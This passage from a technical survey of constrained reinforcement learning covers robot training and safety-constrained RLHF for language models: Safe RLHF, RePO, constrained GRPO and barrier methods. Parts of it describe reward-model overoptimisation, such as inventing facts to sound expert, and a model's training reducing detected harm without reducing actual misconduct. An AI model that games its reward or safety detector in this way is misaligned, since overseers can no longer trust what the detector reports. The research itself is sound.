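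The tasks probably account for much of the difference from Safety Gym. In Safety Gym, hazards often lie on the shortest route to the goal, so avoiding them takes time. A walking robot doesn't have to tilt to move quickly, and a steadier gait may even help. The theory behind ROGER assumes that the best behaviour incurs no penalty, and that small changes to the robot's movements or its policy don't have sudden effects.

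Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong then tested a simulated one-legged hopper that breaks these assumptions, since it can't hop without using torque and falls over easily. With ROGER's weights, it hopped 20% further than with the default reward, used 57% less torque and tilted 59% less. CRPO reached a similar distance but used more than twice as much torque. However, ROGER could no longer guarantee that the robot wouldn't fall. The hopper also spent about the first 50,000 steps mainly reducing the penalties, which slightly delayed its progress. Stricter limits delayed it longer.

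### Samples, computation and tuning

The training runs also differed in length. Safety Gym's simpler robots trained for 10 million steps each and its four-legged robot for 100 million, while 500 of ROGER's short episodes come to roughly 30,000 steps. Most of this gap probably comes from the controllers. ROGER's walking robot used a network that had a built-in rhythm and controlled only eight joints, whereas the Safety Gym robots had to learn all their movements with general-purpose networks.

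Over long training, even a modest limit allows many unsafe steps, which can cause real harm outside a simulator. An agent that stayed exactly at Safety Gym's limit for 10 million steps would take 250,000 unsafe steps.

The extra computation is usually small. ROGER adds about 0.5 milliseconds to each calculation of the weights, or 0.03% of the time the robot spends gathering experience. The violation value takes more computation but is practical to estimate by sampling. At the speeds Marchesini and colleagues measured, 100,000 estimates, each from 100 states, would take about an hour and a half, while the exact method would take six months.

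Tuning can cause many more violations. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong chose each method's settings by grid search, training with many combinations and keeping one that gave high reward and few violations. The fixed penalty's three violations therefore come from a setting that worked well, and exclude any violations in the rejected runs. In simulation those runs only take up computer time, but on a real robot each could end in a fall.

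## Limits in the training of language models

Sensors can measure a robot's torque or tilt but not whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so people have to judge a sample of answers. A second model learns from these judgements to predict how people would judge other answers, and its predictions serve as the cost in a CMDP whose reward is helpfulness.

This builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

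$$\sigma(R_A - R_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If A scores 2 points more than B, this probability is 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model to keep the chatbot close to it.

### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

If someone asks how to become a serial killer, detailed instructions are more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. A single ranking of the two answers mixes these judgements. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore collected the two judgements separately. Workers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness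 and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall ranking.

The harmlessness data train a cost model $C$. For a pair in which people found answer $w$ more harmful than answer $l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(C_w - C_l)\ -\ \log\sigma(s_w C_w)\ -\ \log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for an answer marked harmful and $-1$ for one marked safe. The first term teaches the model which answer is worse. The other two place the boundary between safe and harmful at a cost of zero, so that a limit has a meaning. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that people would call the answer harmful, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

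Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Since this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit, rising and falling with the average violation. The training procedure divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$, so the reward and the cost each have a weight of 0.5 when $\lambda = 1$, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 when $\lambda = 4$. A large multiplier therefore shifts the balance towards safety without making the updates larger.

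### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. In each of three rounds, they generated new answers, had people judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the chatbot. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current chatbot and added the prompts that succeeded. The limit $d$ was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

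The share of answers to the test prompts that the workers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges and GPT-4 also rated the final model much more helpful than the original. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new attacks and new labels. But when Dai and colleagues trained a model on single overall rankings of the first-round answers, it became more helpful and improved much less in harmlessness.

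They also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the multiplier on both measures, as judged by GPT-4. This is better evidence against fixed weights than the robot experiments of Tessler and colleagues, in which the fixed weights were much further apart.

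Later work has kept the reward and cost separate but changed how they are used. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images as input. Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a condition that must hold with high confidence. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a convergence guarantee for the final model instead of for an average over training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights.

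### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. If a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5, its average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". Weak violation has the same problem, except that the offsetting happens between episodes instead of between prompts.

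Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), counts only the excess:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda\max(0,\,C)\big]$$

In the example, the two answers now contribute 0 and 5, so the safe one can't offset the harmful one. In practice, the training procedure separates each batch of answers by the sign of their cost. Safe answers affect training only through their helpfulness, so a model gains nothing by making a polite refusal even safer. Harmful answers also incur the weighted cost.

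The weight $\lambda$ rises by an amount proportional to the average excess, up to a maximum. Like the multipliers on the "never" limits of the robot that stood up, it can't fall.

Peng and colleagues first tried both kinds of limit on a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the limit on average cost didn't make the model safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

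The next table shows their main results for two small models. "Safe" in the third column means a cost of zero or less according to the cost model.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, at the start | 6.2 | 44% | 24% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% | −0.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% | +1.0 |
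| Llama3.2-3B, at the start | 7.5 | 42% | 22% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% | −1.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% | +0.2 |

Safe RLHF brought the average cost far below zero on both models, yet the cost model still classified 9% and 23% of the answers as harmful. The Llama comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained those models themselves, whereas for Alpaca they compared RePO with a model that Dai and colleagues had released.

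RePO still doesn't guarantee that every answer is safe. It applies one weight to all the excesses, so training can allow an excess of 5 on one prompt if that removes an excess of 1 on each of six others. The separate multipliers in Feasible Learning avoid this, but that method revisits the same examples many times, whereas a chatbot writes new answers throughout training.

### Limits on the reward itself

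A limit can also keep a model from earning too much reward. A reward model only approximates what people want, and beyond some point higher scores go with worse answers, a problem called overoptimisation. For example, a chatbot might become wordy or invent facts to sound expert.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply matched the wording of the real next line, and another measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They averaged other automatic measures of text quality as a substitute for human opinion. When they trained a model on either score alone, this average rose and then fell. They used the score at which the average began to fall as a limit.

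They compared three ways of setting limits at the turning points:

- Each score must *reach* its turning point, and the model otherwise stays as close as possible to the original.
- Each score must *equal* its turning point, with the same aim of staying close to the original.
- Each score must stay *at or below* its turning point while the model maximises a weighted sum of the scores.

The first two versions produced better text than ordinary training with fixed weights, and requiring equality did slightly better by the end. With an equality limit, the multiplier can become negative, which pushes a score back down when it goes too high. The third version did worse, probably because the model was trained to raise the same scores that the limits hold down, which made training unstable.

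The limits had to be fairly accurate, since setting them 10% too high or too low reduced quality. The turning points also depended on each other, and limits that allowed for this worked better than limits found for each score separately. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long as planned, the constrained model's quality was more stable than that of the model with fixed weights.

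Finding the turning points took ten training runs, as many as were allowed for tuning the fixed weights. A method that adjusts the limits during a single run saved a lot of computation, though the range of good limits was small and the search may have started near it. All of these methods need some access to the true measure of quality, so a developer who can't check what people think of the answers can't tell where a score stops being useful.

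### A multiplier that cancels out

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), mentioned earlier for mathematics problems, has become a popular replacement for PPO that needs no value function. The model writes several answers to one prompt. The training procedure scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, then makes answers with positive scores more likely.

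This division can remove the effect of a multiplier. Suppose the reward for a harmful request is $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help, and the multiplier adds a penalty of $\lambda p$. Suppose also that two answers have $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.6$.

| Multiplier | Rewards | After standardising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 and 0.4 | +1 and −1 |
| 3 | 0.2 and −1.4 | +1 and −1 |

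The multiplier can rise as far as it likes, and the model receives the same signal.

With several signals the problem is less complete but harder to see. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that when one multiplier rises, the shared standard deviation changes too, which alters the effective weight of the reward and of every other limit. They standardise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers:

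$$A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R} - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{C_{k,i}-\bar C_k}{\sigma_{C_k}}$$

Here $\lambda_R$ is the weight on the reward, and all the weights add up to 1.

This approach was tested on a driving benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. The main goal combined progress and comfort, and the limits required the model to avoid collisions, stay on the road and drive in the right direction in 99% of cases. The table shows an overall score between 0 and 1, which is 0 for any scene with a serious violation.

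| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| imitation of human drivers only | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| limits, standardised together | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| limits, standardised separately | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Training directly on the overall score made the model worse than imitation alone. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the score's zeros, which give a near miss and a disaster the same reward. Limits helped, but the model didn't meet them in these difficult test scenes. With separate standardising, the model stayed on the road in 93% of the real scenes and 83% of the synthetic ones.

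In a test on school mathematics problems, they made correctness a limit and short answers the goal. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, their method solved 71% and 80% of the problems, compared with 60% and 64% for PPO with multipliers. With 7 billion parameters, both methods solved 89%, and the main advantages of theirs were that it gave shorter answers and used no value function.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same separate standardising to models that control robots, using experience simulated by a learned model of the world. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a version whose reward consists only of the weighted costs, much like the case of the robot that learned to stand up without a reward.

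### When the scorer gets the average wrong

A November 2026 experiment in *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) suggests that a multiplier also needs something that makers of harm detectors rarely test. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter model on requests with images, with separate 10% limits on harmful help and on refusing harmless requests. A second language model estimated the probability of each.

This scorer only has to rank answers correctly when it is used to compare them, but its average must also be accurate because the multiplier compares that average with the limit. If the average is too high by $b$, the multiplier steers the true rate towards $0.10 - b$. The scorer's average refusal probability was 18% on answers where the true rate was 2%, so $b$ was 0.16 and the target was −6%. A refusal rate cannot be negative, so the multiplier kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, which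 worked against the limit on harmful help.

The scorer can also underestimate the violation rate, which can leave the limit with no effect on training. If it reports 4% when the true rate is 15%, the measured rate appears to be well below the limit, so the multiplier stays at zero.

Han corrected the scores with a curve fitted to labelled answers from earlier training. About 200 answers per question were enough. The correction applies only to the penalty and the multiplier. The base reward keeps the original scores for ranking, because the curve rises in steps and would give some different answers the same score.

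The table shows averages over three training runs. The limits used Girgis and colleagues' method of separate standardisation, and a different language model judged the answers.

| Training | Harmful help | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| limits, original scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The harm figures cover about 1,000 hostile prompts, and the corrected version did better than standard GRPO in every run. On a separate set of attacks hidden in images, the rate of harmful help fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. The refusal figures come from only 100 requests, and Han reports a refusal rate of at most 2% on a set of 400.

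Adding limits to standard GRPO without separate standardising led to a harmful help rate of 10.2%, worse than with no limits. The multiplier rose above 3 in these runs but did not affect how strongly the model avoided harm, as expected from the two-answer example.

The limits apply to the training prompts, which Han chose because the original model sometimes answered them harmfully. This explains how a limit of 10% could reduce the rate of harmful answers on other prompts, which was already 8.9%. It also means an operator can't infer the rate in actual use directly from the limit.

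### Staying within the limit while learning from people

In all these methods, the model can break its limit during training, which matters if people read its answers or a company deploys an intermediate version. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps every version of the model within the limits with high probability, including the slightly altered versions it tries in order to estimate gradients.

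It maximises the reward plus a logarithmic barrier:

$$J(\pi) + \eta\sum_i \log m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the margin, the distance to limit $i$. The slope of each barrier term is $\eta/m_i$. With $\eta = 0.1$, it is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 2 at a margin of 0.05, so the push away from the limit grows as the model approaches it.

The method uses human judgments instead of a reward or cost model. People judge whether answers are safe, and which of two answers is more helpful or more harmless. The method uses these judgments to make a deliberately low estimate of the margin, and no update may use more than half of that estimate. Like SOOPER, it needs a starting policy that is already within the limits.

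Chen and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model, adjusting only eight parameters. The table compares it with a primal-dual method that also learns directly from human judgements.

| | Barrier | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| versions over the limit | none | 43.5% |
| smallest margin during training | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

The model lost a bit more than a third of the gain in helpfulness by staying safe throughout. The versions from the primal-dual method that happened to be within the limit averaged 2.86, so the method's advantage didn't come entirely from violations.

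The number of judgements is the main obstacle. Each update used 1,024 answers and 512 pairs, with 256 judges for every question. Over 300 updates, this required about 157 million judgements, all simulated with the reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues. In theory, halving the error in the final reward can require 256 times as many judgements. The guarantee also covers only the average harmlessness of each version, not every answer.

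### Fixed penalties for agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that use tools, so a violation may be deleting a file rather than writing a harmful sentence. Microsoft's *ADR-0024*, a design document for its agent-training software Agent Lightning, specifies fixed penalties rather than multipliers. The software subtracts a small, moderate or large amount from the reward, depending on the violation's severity, and a critical violation ends the episode. Developers can change the penalties for each deployment. The software also records the rule, severity and step of each violation, and whether it blocked the action, so people can check later what the agent did.

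This makes severity explicit but does not limit how often violations may occur. An agent can still gain from many small violations if they help it finish enough tasks.

GRPO may also erase differences in the size of the penalties. Suppose an agent makes four equally successful attempts, and one of them breaks a rule. After standardising, that attempt gets the same score whether the violation was minor or serious, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty.

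Another alternative to explicit limits is to grade several aspects of an agent's behaviour separately. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's helpfulness and the safety of its tool choices, tool inputs and replies. It reports better safety than standard training methods, with competitive task performance. Separate grades give more information than a single grade for refusing, but they don't determine how much harm is acceptable.

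### Undetected violations

All these methods learn from detected violations. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 86% of test answers correctly. Suppose it is equally accurate on safe and harmful answers, and a well-trained chatbot gives 20 harmful answers in 1,000. The cost model would catch 17 of them and also flag 137 of the 980 safe ones. Nearly nine in ten flagged answers would be safe, so further training would mostly discourage safe answers, and the three harmful answers the model missed would go unpenalised.

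Errors like these also matter because training against a detector can reduce detections without reducing misconduct. The results of Peng and colleagues may show this. Before training, the cost model rated 20 percentage points more of Alpaca's answers as safe than GPT-4 did. The gap was 39 points after Safe RLHF and 24 after RePO. But GPT-4 and the cost model judged mostly different prompts, and GPT-4's may have been harder to improve on.

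The turning points that Moskovitz and colleagues found for reward models may also exist for cost models. If so, lowering the average cost from −3 to −12 might exploit the cost model's mistakes without making the answers safer. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by attacking the language model and training a new cost model in every round, though they note that human feedback is expensive.

Better detection wouldn't help where the rule is unclear. The 14 harm categories include "Controversial Topics, Politics" and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying. One person could consider a balanced summary of an election dispute harmful, while another could find it useful. Dai and colleagues wrote guides with examples, kept only 70 of about 200 applicants and sometimes met the labelling firm's staff daily to settle unclear cases, yet workers disagreed about safety a third of the time. A cost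 model trained on their labels gives every answer a precise score, but a limit on that score also enforces the compromises in the labels.
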